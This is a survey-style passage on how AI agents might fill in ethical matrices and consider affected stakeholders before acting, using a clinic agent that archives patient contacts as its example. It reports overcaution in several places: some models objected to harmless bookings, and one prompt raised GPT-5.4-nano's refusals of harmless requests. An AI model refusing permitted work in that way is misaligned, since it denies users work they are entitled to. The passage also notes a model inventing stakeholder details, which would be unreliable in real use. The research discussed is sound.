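The closest evidence on moral questions is about verdicts rather than scores. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from an internet forum. Small edits to the story changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again without edits. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. When the researchers changed the structure of the request, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts from different structures agreed only 67.6% of the time. The point-of-view result is worrying for the clinic's agent because it hears about the patients from the manager's point of view.

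*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in models, found much less sensitivity to the order of the answer options. The models' average results in the original and reversed orders correlated at 0.93 for closed answers and 0.73 for open ones. But an average can stay the same while individual answers move in opposite directions, and in a matrix one cell may matter more than all the others.

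A model's scores can also be consistent but wrong. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording moral scenarios moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4's by only 0.42, which suggests that the model missed changes in meaning that people noticed. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that models often agreed closely on scales whose steps were out of order. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have found that model raters avoid the ends of a scale, so a harm that deserves −2 may get −1. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests separately whether a moral verdict stays the same when the order of presentation changes and whether it withstands the user's own premises. The clinic's agent could pass the first test and still accept the manager's premise that these contacts don't matter.

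A developer can't rely on any single score but can make the score less important. In the template below, the agent writes down the effect and the evidence before giving a score, so a person can check the score against them. Only the sign of the score triggers a response, so a −1 that should have been −2 still gets attention.

### One record for each cell

The template takes its parties and principles from the ethical matrix. Its label for each party's relation to the action comes from value-sensitive design. It uses salience theory only to identify who could object, not to rank the parties. The agent fills in one record for each combination of option, party and principle. This is the record for the clinic's most serious problem.

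| Field | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Option | A possible action | Archive all 400 contacts |
| Party | A group that the action affects | 37 patients with a test due |
| Relation | Direct or indirect | Indirect |
| Can object in time | Yes, no or unknown | No |
| Principle | Wellbeing, autonomy or fairness | Wellbeing |
| Specification | What the principle requires for this party | They hear in time about tests that the clinic has ordered |
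| Source of specification | Policy, developer or model's draft | Clinic policy |
| Predicted effect | The change from doing nothing, or "unknown" | Reminders stop, and some patients may miss the test |
| Evidence | Records that support the prediction, or "none" | The archive list and the list of tests due |
| Score | −2 to +2, or "unknown" | −2 |

The template has no field for a total and ends with one field for a verdict on the whole action, which only the accountable person fills in. For a workshop deciding whether to license a technology, Mepham and colleagues suggest qualified approval, qualified rejection, firm rejection or "don't know", with the qualifications written out. A clinic would also need plain approval, since most requests to an office agent have nothing wrong with them.

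The procedure for filling in the records goes like this:

```
parties = required rows
        + everyone whose records the action changes
        + other groups that the model suggests

for each party and each principle:
    specification = the approved text, or else the model's draft
    facts = the records that show whether the specification holds
    if the facts divide the party into groups:
        replace the party with those groups

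options = the requested action
        + the same action without any group that it would harm
        + asking the person first

for each option, party and principle:
    label the party's relation, and whether it can object in time
    write the predicted effect, compared with doing nothing
    attach the evidence
    score the effect, or write "unknown" if there is no evidence

if the requested action has a negative score
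   for a party that cannot object in time:
    stop and show those records to the person
    list the unknowns underneath
    leave the judgement field empty
```

The order of the steps matters. At first the clinic's 400 patients are one party. The agent has to look up the tests to separate the 37, and only then can it consider archiving only the other 363. An agent that started by comparing the options it already had would have only "archive" and "don't archive" to choose from.

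Code can compare the contacts with the list of tests, but the model has to specify patients' wellbeing in a way that makes the list relevant. If the model had specified it as "no unwanted messages", nothing would have led it to open the list, and archiving every contact would have scored +1.

### The clinic's matrix, filled in

Value-sensitive design produced six parties for the clinic. The office manager and the reception staff can share a row because both gain from a shorter list and a smaller bill, leaving five rows. The messaging company keeps its row because a British matrix on cleaning up polluted land also had one for technology providers. Each score is relative to leaving all 400 contacts as they are.

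| Party and principle | Specification | Archive all 400 | Archive all but the 37 | Ask the manager first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff, wellbeing | Affordable costs and manageable work | +1: lower bill | +1: about 91% of the saving | 0: the saving waits |
| Office staff, autonomy | The manager decides with the facts in front of her | −1: she doesn't know about the 37 | −1: the agent changes her instruction | +1: she decides knowing the facts |
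| Office staff, fairness | Nobody gets an unfair share of extra work | Unknown: puzzled patients may ring reception | Unknown: puzzled patients may ring reception | 0 |
| 37 patients, wellbeing | They hear in time about tests that the clinic has ordered | **−2: some may miss the test** | 0: reminders continue | 0 |
| 37 patients, autonomy | They can choose whether to have the test | −1: they may not know there is a choice | 0 | 0 |
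| 37 patients, fairness | They get the same notice as others with a test due | −1: only they get no reminder | 0 | 0 |
| 363 patients, wellbeing | They hear in time about tests that the clinic has ordered | 0: no test due | 0: no test due | 0 |
| 363 patients, autonomy | They have a say in whether the clinic contacts them | Unknown: nobody has asked them | Unknown: nobody has asked them | 0 |
| 363 patients, fairness | The same rule covers all patients in their position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
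| Doctors, wellbeing | Manageable work | −1: they chase missing results | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors, autonomy | Their orders stand unless they withdraw them | −1: the office undermines an order | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors, fairness | They don't take the blame for others' mistakes | Unknown: who answers for a missed test? | 0 | 0 |
| Messaging company, wellbeing | A viable business | 0: slightly less revenue | 0: slightly less revenue | 0 |
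| Messaging company, autonomy | It can run its own business | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Messaging company, fairness | The clinic keeps to its contract | Unknown: there may be a minimum volume | Unknown: there may be a minimum volume | 0 |

The cell in bold shows the harm because the 37 patients have their own row. If all patients shared a single row, a model could reasonably have scored the loss of reminders as 0. The example makes the job look easier than it is, because its specification already points towards tests. A model that has not been told about the 37 has to produce that specification itself.

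The last column has no negative scores, but that is little reason to prefer asking the manager. Almost any question to her would get a column of zeros, because asking postpones every effect and takes a minute of her time. Forty such questions a day would take forty minutes. Asking is not really an alternative to the other two options, because she would still have to choose between them or think of something better.

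### The cost of 45 cells

Five parties, three principles and three options make 45 cells. Each cell needs a predicted effect and a score, and the 15 specifications are the same for every option, which makes 105 judgements in total. Scoring in both directions, as Kim and colleagues advise, raises the total to 150. If a model's scores were as unsteady as the sentiment ratings that Jo and colleagues collected, about four of the 45 cells would move between low, middle and high when a developer redesigned the scale. At the overall rate of 20%, nine of the cells would move.

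This takes much less time than a workshop, for which Mepham and colleagues advise allowing three months of preparation, a day or two for the event, and a month for the final report. But a government runs one workshop for each technology, whereas an office agent may act hundreds of times a day. At 30 words each, the predicted effects alone would take 1,350 words per action.

Nothing changes while the manager is deciding, so code can fill 14 of the 15 cells for asking first. It can also copy seven cells from the column for archiving everyone into the column for archiving all but the 37. That leaves the model 24 effects to write. Code can also decide when to use the template, for example only when an action changes many records or affects someone outside the conversation. A message to one colleague about lunch wouldn't qualify. Booking a single appointment might not qualify either, but one booking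 can do serious harm, so a limit based on numbers alone would miss some important cases.

The manager's reading time is a bigger constraint than computing time. At ten seconds a cell, she would need seven and a half minutes to read the whole matrix, which is too long for this task. Under the stopping rule she sees five records, three about the 37 patients and two about their doctors, with four unknowns listed below them. All five negative scores come from the same fact, which is that 37 of the 400 patients have a test due. The agent can therefore ask her one question, whether those 37 should stay on the list. The last field stays empty until she says yes, and then it reads "qualified approval: keep the 37".

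## Language models that fill in matrices for human reviewers

The clinic's manager would read five records before a single action. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to fill in much larger tables for the people who build or buy AI systems. These people read the tables at design time, before the system affects anyone, and decide what to change. The researchers checked what the models wrote, so their studies give some evidence of how well a model can draft rows and cells.

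### Columns that name faults

These tables go back to 2020, when the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and the philosopher Hanna Gunn proposed using the ethical matrix to examine the benefits and harms of AI systems. According to *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), the rows in this version are still affected groups, but a column can be an ethical principle such as justice, a technical concept such as accuracy, or a bad outcome such as a false positive. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) reports that versions for data science typically use the columns for a system's faults, such as unrepresentative data or a bad proxy, and the cells for harms or concerns.

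This leads people to write in each cell what happens to a group when the system goes wrong, instead of what a principle requires for that group. Engineers can act on these entries more easily. If most of the serious harms appear under false negatives, they can tune the system to miss fewer cases, but they can't tell from "infringes autonomy" which part to repair.

But a table of faults has no place for the harm a system does when it works as intended. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and mention attempts to predict criminality from people's appearance. The clinic's agent is similar, because it archived exactly the contacts the manager described. Someone could treat the manager's rule as the fault, since it uses 24 months without a visit as a proxy for no longer needing reminders. Tantalaki and colleagues include a column for poor proxies, which they call measurement bias, and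 this might lead someone to notice the 37 patients. A column for wellbeing would do so more directly, because nobody would have to find fault with the rule first.

### How AHA! fills a cell

AHA! (short for Anticipating Harms of AI) drafts a table of this kind in five steps.

1. A user describes the planned system in a sentence or two. In one test case, a clinic wants software that scans medical records to determine whether patients have a certain disease.
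2. A language model lists the stakeholders, who become the rows. The researchers used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, and showed it one list that they had written for a hiring system. That list included the applicant, the hiring manager, the applicant's family and future applicants.
3. The user chooses the faults that become the columns. The study had 16, which came from four two-way choices: a false positive or a false negative, a single error or a repeated one, a severe error or one of unstated severity, and a named type of harm (such as financial strain) or none.
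4. The program writes a vignette, a short fictional scenario, for each cell. It puts the reader in the stakeholder's place and breaks off at a phrase such as "you may be harmed because".
5. Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, finish the sentence, and so does GPT-3.

The researchers first tested the vignettes. Crowd workers engaged more deeply when they had to imagine being the stakeholder than when they read about somebody else. When a vignette left out what the system's verdict would lead to, both the workers and GPT-3 described ways of misusing the system instead of the consequences of its errors. The researchers therefore added this information where it was unclear, for example that the software would notify an employee's manager.

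The main study covered hiring, loans, disease diagnosis, the moderation of social media posts, and software that scans employees' emails for toxic language. Three crowd workers completed each vignette, and GPT-3 completed it three times. The researchers rejected about 40% of the workers' answers, mostly as spam or gibberish, and asked for new ones. They ended up with answers from 98 workers they trusted, and 4,113 harms in total.

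They read all of them and judged only 7% meaningless, and 63% of those came from crowd workers. That is impressive for such an old model, but the standard was loose. A harm had to make sense, be a real harm and fit the scenario, but it didn't have to fall on the stakeholder in that row. For example, in a case where the software misses a disease, one harm listed for the medical community was that the patient may spread it, which is a harm to the public.

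The unfinished sentence also presupposed a harm, so nobody could answer that the stakeholder would be fine. The study therefore can't show how often a model reports harm where there is none. A designer can tolerate some imaginary harms, but an agent that stopped for each of them would be useless. Zhou and colleagues found that the non-reasoning models they tested objected to many harmless bookings.

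Buçinca and colleagues also counted how many types of harm, such as lost privacy or wasted time, each source produced for the average stakeholder.

| Scenario | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning emails | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

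Crowd workers and GPT-3 did about equally well alone, and the two together did significantly better in every scenario. But the combined figures come from six answers per vignette and the others from three, so the total would probably have risen even if the two sources had been identical. Six answers from GPT-3 alone would have made a fairer comparison. There is better evidence that the two sources wrote about different kinds of harm. GPT-3 wrote more about lost opportunities, poor service and wellbeing, and the workers more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotypes. The difference was significant in every scenario except hiring.

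Naming a type of harm changed the mix of answers in all five scenarios, and switching between false positives and false negatives clearly changed it in three. Varying whether the error was severe and whether it was repeated made the table four times as wide, but did not significantly change the answers or produce noticeably different harms. The wording of the vignettes may explain this, since the one for a repeated error sometimes differed only in mentioning "posts" instead of "a post".

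### From thinking up harms to reviewing them

The study produced an average of about 820 harms per scenario. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need more than two and a quarter hours to read the finished table for one scenario.

Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine people with expertise in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each participant first brainstormed harms for a scenario and then browsed the harms the program had listed for it, grouped by stakeholder and type. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One realised they had forgotten the content moderators, who have a stressful job. Another remarked that it is easy to forget a job applicant's competitors and family.

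A designer who thinks only about users would overlook these people, so the rows seem to have been useful. But the first scenario usually took 30 to 35 minutes, including the brainstorming, which left less than three seconds for each harm. The participants can't have read most of the harms. They judged a sample, and it is hard to know whether they would have thought of those harms with more time.

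One participant with a lot of experience reviewing such assessments worried that with so many harms "the work is actually going through and filtering out what are the actionable harms". Buçinca and colleagues accept that their program may replace the problem of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. People who think up harms themselves will miss some, but a reviewer who is tired by the three-hundredth harm may skip an important one while the file still shows that someone reviewed it.

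Participants disagreed about when to use the program. Some wanted it at the start, because product teams without training often don't know where to begin. Others wanted teams to do their own thinking first, so that they wouldn't just tick boxes or paste in the generated text. Buçinca and colleagues recommend the program mainly as a second check, after a team has tried on its own.

Another participant imagined getting a bigger budget by telling an executive that a product had 700 legal issues. The number would be misleading because it depends on how many answers the program collects for each vignette. Collecting twice as many answers would roughly double the number without making the product any more dangerous.

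One participant asked for a ranking by severity, which would shorten the reviewer's work. Another objected, asking who would assign the scores and whose values they would reflect. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could rate severity but urge caution about automating such decisions.

### Rights, severity and likelihood

Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, tried having a model produce the ratings. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to assess how a high-risk AI system affects people's fundamental rights. They wanted to automate part of this work, which may be expensive for small organisations. AHA!'s code and prompts weren't public, so they built their own version, AFRIA, from the published description. AFRIA uses GPT-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model than AHA!'s, and doesn't use crowd workers.

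AFRIA is a chain of prompts. The model lists stakeholders, writes a vignette for each cell, and states the harm it describes. The user can also have the model name the fundamental rights at stake, propose countermeasures, and rate severity and likelihood from low to very high. Each answer goes into a later prompt, so an early mistake can carry through to all the later ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same five scenarios and judged 2,189 cells by hand. Their standard was stricter than AHA!'s because the harm had to fall on the stakeholder in that row. They report meaningful harms in 93.7% of cells after excluding the 9.1% whose vignettes made no sense. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 85%. The model sometimes confused the stakeholders' roles. In one cell, the recipient of toxic emails was harmed because the software failed to detect the recipient's own toxic language.

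The model did much worse with rights. Of the cells with a sensible vignette, 58.2% named a right that was really at stake for that stakeholder, which is about 53% of all 168 cells. In one mistake, a hiring system treated job candidates unfairly, and the model concluded that this infringed the hiring manager's right to non-discrimination.

Naming the right that a harm infringes is similar to specifying a principle for a group, so this result is also relevant to Mepham's columns. It suggests that a model that can describe a harm may still be poor at explaining whose claim the harm violates and why. The sample was small, though, and a cell also failed if the model only named the wrong right, such as the right to life instead of the right to health. A current model would probably do better, but a developer would have to test that before letting the model write specifications.

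The countermeasures mostly made sense on a first reading, but the ratings were useless because almost every harm was rated severe and likely. This is probably because the model had to rate each harm's likelihood from a description of the harm, with no information about how often the system made errors or how many people it affected. A story about a patient who goes untreated supports a rating of "severe" but provides no basis for estimating a probability. AFRIA's scale also had no "unknown" option, unlike the template for the clinic's agent.

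Zhang and colleagues also tried to have the model sort the generated harms and rights into categories, but this failed, so they sorted them by hand.

### Choosing harms from a fixed list

Replacing free text with a list of options also reduces the reading. Tantalaki and colleagues did this in ECHO, whose five columns are biases that can enter a system at different stages: unrepresentative data, poor proxies, design choices that make a model less accurate for some groups, tests on the wrong population, and use in a setting the system wasn't designed for.

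The study covered disease diagnosis and hiring. GPT-4 proposed many stakeholders, and the researchers kept four for each field. For diagnosis these were patients, marginalised groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution. GPT-4 also drafted the scenarios, which the researchers refined. There were 40 vignettes, one for each combination of the two fields, five biases and four stakeholders.

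The judges were 251 students, mostly in computer science, who had first attended an hour-long lecture on AI bias and harm. Each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT answered every vignette as one extra voter. Each cell shows the harms that at least half of the voters chose, or the most popular ones if no harm reached half.

The columns made surprisingly little difference to the main result for patients. Worse health or wellbeing was the most popular harm, or tied for most popular, under all five biases, with 47% to 80% of the votes. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the choice of harms depended on the type of bias for each of the eight stakeholders. They found clear evidence of this only for marginalised patients (p = 0.001). For four other stakeholders the p-values were between 0.07 and 0.10, which they treat as tentative. They then tested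 for links between individual biases and harms. For patients, four of the 45 combinations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two.

The fixed list also made some answers ambiguous. For the healthcare institution, at least half of the voters chose "diminished health and well-being" under four of the five biases. An institution has no health, and Tantalaki and colleagues interpret the answer as damage to its reputation, which was not an option on the list. But the students may have been thinking of the patients and put a harm in the wrong row, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. With free-text answers, a reader could tell which they meant.

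ECHO shows more about students than about models, because ChatGPT cast one vote alongside about 16 human votes in each vignette and the researchers pooled them. The matrix therefore doesn't show how well the model would have filled in the cells alone.

### Starting from harms that have happened

Reviewers can't easily tell which generated harms are realistic. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) shows users real incidents that could happen again with their product. The system holds 2,034 incidents from a public register of AI failures and controversies, along with 10,443 products. It doesn't produce a matrix, but unlike AHA! and AFRIA, it gives reviewers evidence that a type of harm has occurred.

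When a user describes a product, GPT-4o assigns it a value for each of eight features, such as its technology, field of use and target users. The program has the same features for every incident and scores how relevant each incident is:

```
relevance = S(w1*m1 + ... + w8*m8 + w9*similarity + b)
```

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't. The similarity term compares the two descriptions. The program learns the weights and the constant *b* from examples, and *S* is a function that turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The user normally sees the five incidents with the highest scores, which is far less to read than 820 harms. A model adds a scenario for the user's own product, suggested countermeasures, and ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. Users can change the ratings.

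When a language model compared the recommendations with those of a generic baseline, it chose RiskLens in 86.2% of cases. Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people with some knowledge of AI to use the system, added 13 features in response, and retrained it. The new version won 91.4% of comparisons with the same baseline, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers had also revised the judging criteria. Both figures also partly reflect agreement between models, since GPT-4o supplied the relevance scores used to train the program. The researchers checked a sample of the first round of judgements against people's.

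The participants' additions may be more informative than the win rates. They included the vulnerable groups that a product affects and the safeguards already in place. The original eight features, which the researchers had designed with GPT-4o's help, described a product's target users but left out anyone else it might affect, whom value-sensitive design calls indirect stakeholders.

### Direct, indirect or excluded

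*Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom system in which a model sorts stakeholders that people have proposed. The system adapts Judgment Call, a workshop game based on value-sensitive design, for 45 science and engineering students. Groups of three discussed a fictional contact lens that records what its wearer sees. Three GPT-4o agents representing care ethics, duty-based ethics and pragmatism joined each group, and a fourth acted as facilitator.

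In the first stage, the group proposes stakeholders. For each one, the facilitator records a name, a sentence on how the lens concerns them, and a label of direct, indirect or excluded (people whom the design leaves out). It then selects up to ten for the later stages. The developers used a setting that forces the model to answer in a fixed format, and it always did. They don't report checking whether the labels were right, and a program that checks the format can't confirm, for example, that a passer-by belongs under "indirect".

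The prompt also tells the model to invent a connection between a stakeholder and the product if the student didn't give one. The invented connection then goes on the group's shared board alongside the students' own ideas. This does little harm in a classroom, where students can challenge it. A clinic that relied on such a record would need to know which connections came from a person.

After the session, students rated their own awareness of ethical issues much higher than before (an effect size of 1.43, where 0.8 usually counts as large). Their ratings of their ability to reason about consequences rose almost as much. There was no comparison group, so an hour's discussion of ethics without AI could have produced the same gain. Some of the students' comments do suggest that the model contributed. One student had started with "everyone indirectly affected" as a stakeholder, until an AI participant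 suggested a pedestrian on the street.

The students still rated one another above the AI participants for contribution, diversity of ideas and influence, and complained that the AI participants agreed with almost everything. But they addressed 59 of their 74 questions, or about 80%, to the AI participants, when an even spread would have been 60%. Some found it less awkward to question a machine than a classmate. This made the discussion easier to join, but the students talked to one another less.

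### Rows without records

None of these studies measured how many important stakeholders a model leaves out when it writes the list alone. Buçinca and colleagues edited GPT-3's lists before using them, AFRIA's model started from those lists, Tantalaki and colleagues kept four names from a long list, and the classroom model sorted what students and AI participants had proposed. The evidence for matrix cells is better, since researchers read thousands of them and found most plausible. But a plausible harm may never happen, and none of the studies followed a system into use to see which predicted harms occurred.

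The models also worked from short descriptions of a system, without access to records. GPT-3's rows for disease diagnosis included the patient, future patients, nurses and insurers. The model could not have produced a row for "37 patients with a test due", because only the clinic's files show that those patients exist. An agent at run time has those files, but no reviewer reads every cell before it acts.

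A design-time table could still help the clinic. Suppose a developer had described the agent's job as archiving the contacts of patients who haven't visited for two years. A model asked to finish "you are a patient, and you may be harmed because" might well have mentioned a missed test. The developer could then have written a rule that, before archiving a contact, the agent must check whether the patient is on the list of tests due. The agent then wouldn't need to foresee the harm itself. But the developer would first have had to spot the line about a missed test among several hundred others.

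## Prompts that make a model consider stakeholders before it decides

A table that a developer reads at design time helps only with the harms someone spots in it. Another approach is to make the model consider each affected party every time it makes a decision. Researchers have tried this on written moral questions. Their prompts clearly change what a model writes, but there is much less evidence that they would change what an agent does.

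### Imagining oneself as each stakeholder

*Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that people choose more responsibly when they have to live with the results. A language model doesn't have to live with the results of its choices, so the paper's method has it simulate accountability by imagining itself as each person in a situation. Sel and colleagues say this doesn't actually hold the model accountable. The accountable person in the clinic's template, by contrast, has to answer for the result.

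The model reads about something a character has done and answers these questions one at a time:

1. Who are the stakeholders, including the main character?
2. What are the character's motives, and do they fit social norms?
3. What could the action lead to for each stakeholder?
4. If you were each stakeholder, how much would the action affect you? (This is the empathy exercise.)
5. What are the best and worst possible outcomes, and how likely are they? (This is the risk assessment.)
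6. What do these outcomes amount to?

It then decides whether the action was right or wrong for the collective good of the stakeholders, and picks an answer from a list. Sel and colleagues describe the whole process as a search for the action with the best expected result:

```
choice = the action a that maximises the average of Agg(u1(x), ..., un(x))
```

Here *x* is a scenario that might follow from the action, each *u* is how well one stakeholder fares in it, and *Agg* combines the stakeholders' results into one number. *Agg* could be a sum or the result for whoever fares worst. At the clinic, a sum might favour archiving all 400 contacts, while the worst-off rule would protect a patient who may miss a test. The prompt doesn't specify which to use, so the model weighs the stakeholders in its own way.

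Sel and colleagues also prove that if the model imagines *n* scenarios, the chance that its estimate is wrong by more than *M* × *D* + *t* is at most *σ*²/(*nt*²). *M* is the largest possible size of the combined score, *D* measures how far the model's scenarios differ from what would really happen, *σ*² is the variance of the scores, and *t* is any margin above zero. Imagining more scenarios makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce *D*, so it can't correct the error of a model that never imagines a missed test.

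The proof assumes the model already scores and combines the stakeholders' results correctly. Sel and colleagues don't think this is a strong assumption, because scoring a detailed scenario should be fairly easy. But people who use the ethical matrix find weighing the hardest part, and two governments reached opposite decisions about bST partly because they weighed cows and farmers differently.

The prompt did well on three standard tests. In one, the model reads two unrelated one-line stories, such as someone faking a stomach ache to leave work early and someone locking their sleeping parents' gun safe. It then chooses among four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". Guessing would score 25% on this test and 50% on the other two, which offer two options.

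| Test and model | Question only | "Think step by step" | Skin-in-the-Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 52% | 71% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| Moral scenarios, Mistral-7B | 38% | 37% | 58% |
| Moral stories, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 88% | 94% |
| Moral stories, GPT-4 | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Moral stories, Mistral-7B | 60% | 54% | 85% |
| Commonsense morality, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 92% | 96% |
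| Commonsense morality, GPT-4 | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Commonsense morality, Mistral-7B | 66% | 67% | 94% |

The headline improvement of up to 70% is the relative increase from 42% to 71%, a rise of 29 percentage points. Three of OpenAI's older, weaker models scored close to chance on every test with every prompt.

Sel and colleagues then added the steps in sequence to measure the effect of each. The empathy exercise and the risk assessment helped most, raising accuracy on the moral scenarios by 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6% for Davinci, an older OpenAI model. Listing the stakeholders helped less than imagining their positions. Asking only about the worst case gave 62% accuracy and asking only about the best case gave 65%, compared with 71% for both together. People who classified the remaining mistakes on this test attributed 31% of them to pessimism, meaning that the model had overestimated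 the chance of a bad outcome.

Ten paraphrased versions of the questions averaged 70.5% accuracy, so the exact wording hardly mattered. Accuracy did depend on asking the questions separately. When Sel and colleagues put them all in one prompt, it fell to 20%, which is worse than guessing, and a single prompt with only the best-performing questions reached 22%. An agent's developer would be tempted to combine the questions, because six or more extra model calls before every action take time and money.

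More than 90% of the stakeholder lists passed the check, but the check was very lenient. GPT-4 passed any list that included all the characters people had labelled in the scenario, however many other names it contained.

Skin-in-the-Game is mostly of historical interest now, since GPT-4 had little left to gain on the easier tests. Its results are still useful because the tests had right answers, although those answers reflected ordinary American morality as of 2020. However, the model was judging what someone else had already done, and a sentence or two contained all the relevant facts.

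### Five sections of a story

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tried something simpler, a single change to a model's standing instructions. They wanted to address two faults in the trace, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In "stakeholder collapse", the model names at most one party with something at stake. In "uncertainty suppression", it commits to an action without mentioning anything unknown. In their example, a city council is deciding whether to turn two blocks of a downtown street into a pedestrian plaza. A model may approve the plan in a few sentences without mentioning the merchants, the delivery drivers or the people who need to park close to a door.

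Their prompt makes the model write a first-person story in five sections:

1. **Protagonist:** who is deciding, in what role, and what they know.
2. **Stakeholders:** whose lives the decision touches, and what each has at stake.
3. **Consequences:** what each possible action leads to for each stakeholder, at least two steps ahead.
4. **Uncertainty:** what remains unknown about each of those futures.
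5. **Commitment:** a decision, with the reasons for preferring it.

The test of the prompt used 100 everyday dilemmas from the public DailyDilemmas collection and four models: GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. Each model answered each dilemma 5 or 20 times. With the usual instruction to think step by step, 15% to 31% of traces named at most one stakeholder, depending on the model. With the five-section prompt, this fell to between 0% and 1.2%. The share of traces with no stated uncertainty fell from 50–72% to 1–24%, and most of the remaining cases came from the two Claude models.

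In one dilemma, a project manager's most important colleague falls seriously ill. Thinking step by step, GPT-5.4-nano referred only to "the team member". With the five sections, it called her Maya and listed her, the manager, the team, a leadership sponsor, the customers and compliance as stakeholders. This answer is much fuller, but the model invented some of the details. At a real company, someone would have to check whether there was a sponsor.

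Cooper and Velásquez had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano count the stakeholders and expressions of uncertainty in the traces, and nobody checked the traces by hand. The main count never came from the model that had written the trace. The two judges gave exactly the same number of stakeholders 56% of the time and the same uncertainty score 41% of the time. Most disagreements were small, and Grok, as a third judge, found the same direction of effect. The judges agreed well enough to support a fall from 31% to about 1%, but not small differences between counts.

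When the researchers reran the baseline step-by-step prompt on GPT-5.4-nano a day later, on 30 of the dilemmas, neither fault appeared. They suspect that the provider had updated the model, though the smaller sample may explain part of the change. A developer could therefore adopt a prompt to fix a fault that the model no longer has.

### Removing one section at a time

To find out what each section contributes, Cooper and Velásquez removed them one by one and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 of the dilemmas. The results below use Cliff's delta, which compares every output from the shortened prompt with every output from the full one. It is the share of pairs in which the shortened prompt's output scores higher, minus the share in which the full prompt's output does. 0 means no difference, and −1 means that every output from the shortened prompt scored lower than every output from the full one.

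| Section removed | Stakeholders named | Steps of consequence traced | Uncertainty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | −0.10 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Stakeholders | −0.41 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Consequences | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Uncertainty | +0.07 | 0.00 | −0.92 |
| Commitment | +0.17 | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Each of the three middle sections of the prompt mainly affects what it asks for. Without the uncertainty section, the model expresses barely more doubt than it does when thinking step by step. Removing the stakeholder section has less effect, probably because a model that traces consequences has to mention the people they affect. The evidence for the consequences section is the weakest, because the judges agreed so poorly on how many steps a trace contained that the paper leaves this measure out of its main claims.

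Cooper and Velásquez take the pattern as evidence that the sections work as intended and that the effect isn't just a matter of length. That is a fair reading, but the model may also have listed stakeholders simply because the prompt asked it to. The experiment didn't measure the model's decisions, so it doesn't show that any section improved them.

### A wordy prompt does much of the same

The five-section prompt generally produced traces five to seven times as long as those from the step-by-step prompt, and longer traces leave more room for stakeholder names and expressions of doubt. After a statistical adjustment for length, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok still named more stakeholders with the five-section prompt, but the two Claude models no longer did.

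Each model also answered each dilemma once with a wordy control prompt, which instructed it to think in detail, explore "multiple angles from every relevant perspective" and state its uncertainty before committing. In the table, a positive delta means the five sections scored higher than the control prompt.

| Model | Delta, stakeholders | Delta, uncertainty | Wordy prompt: at most one stakeholder | Wordy prompt: no uncertainty |
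|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | +0.90 | +0.93 | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.79 | +0.13 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.88 | +0.65 | 1% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | +0.14 | −0.44 | 0% | 0% |

The wordy prompt cut stakeholder collapse to between 0% and 3%, so most of the improvement on that fault doesn't require five sections. It was also better than the five-section prompt at getting the Claude models to admit any uncertainty at all, since 20% to 25% of their five-section traces still admitted none. The five-section prompt did produce longer lists of stakeholders on three models. Cooper and Velásquez also claim that it has a large advantage on uncertainty for three of the four models, but their table shows one for only two, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

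They call this a matched-budget control, but they matched only the maximum length, and a model can stop well before reaching it. Grok is the only model whose wordy answers they report as longer than its five-section answers (2.3 times the length of a step-by-step answer, compared with 1.6 times). It is also the only model for which the advantage in stakeholders almost vanished and the advantage in uncertainty reversed. Length may therefore explain more of the difference than they allow.

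The control also includes a request for perspectives and uncertainty, so it is a short version of the same prompt. Cooper and Velásquez didn't run a comparison with a long but irrelevant prompt, which is needed in light of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

As a side effect, the five-section instructions made GPT-5.4-nano refuse 23.6% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 13.6%, and 68% of requests that really were dangerous, up from 51%. The other three models didn't change significantly. Cooper and Velásquez treat this as a calibration problem in one model. They may be right, but an office agent that refuses an extra tenth of harmless requests that look dangerous would soon annoy its users.

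### More names, the right names and a better action

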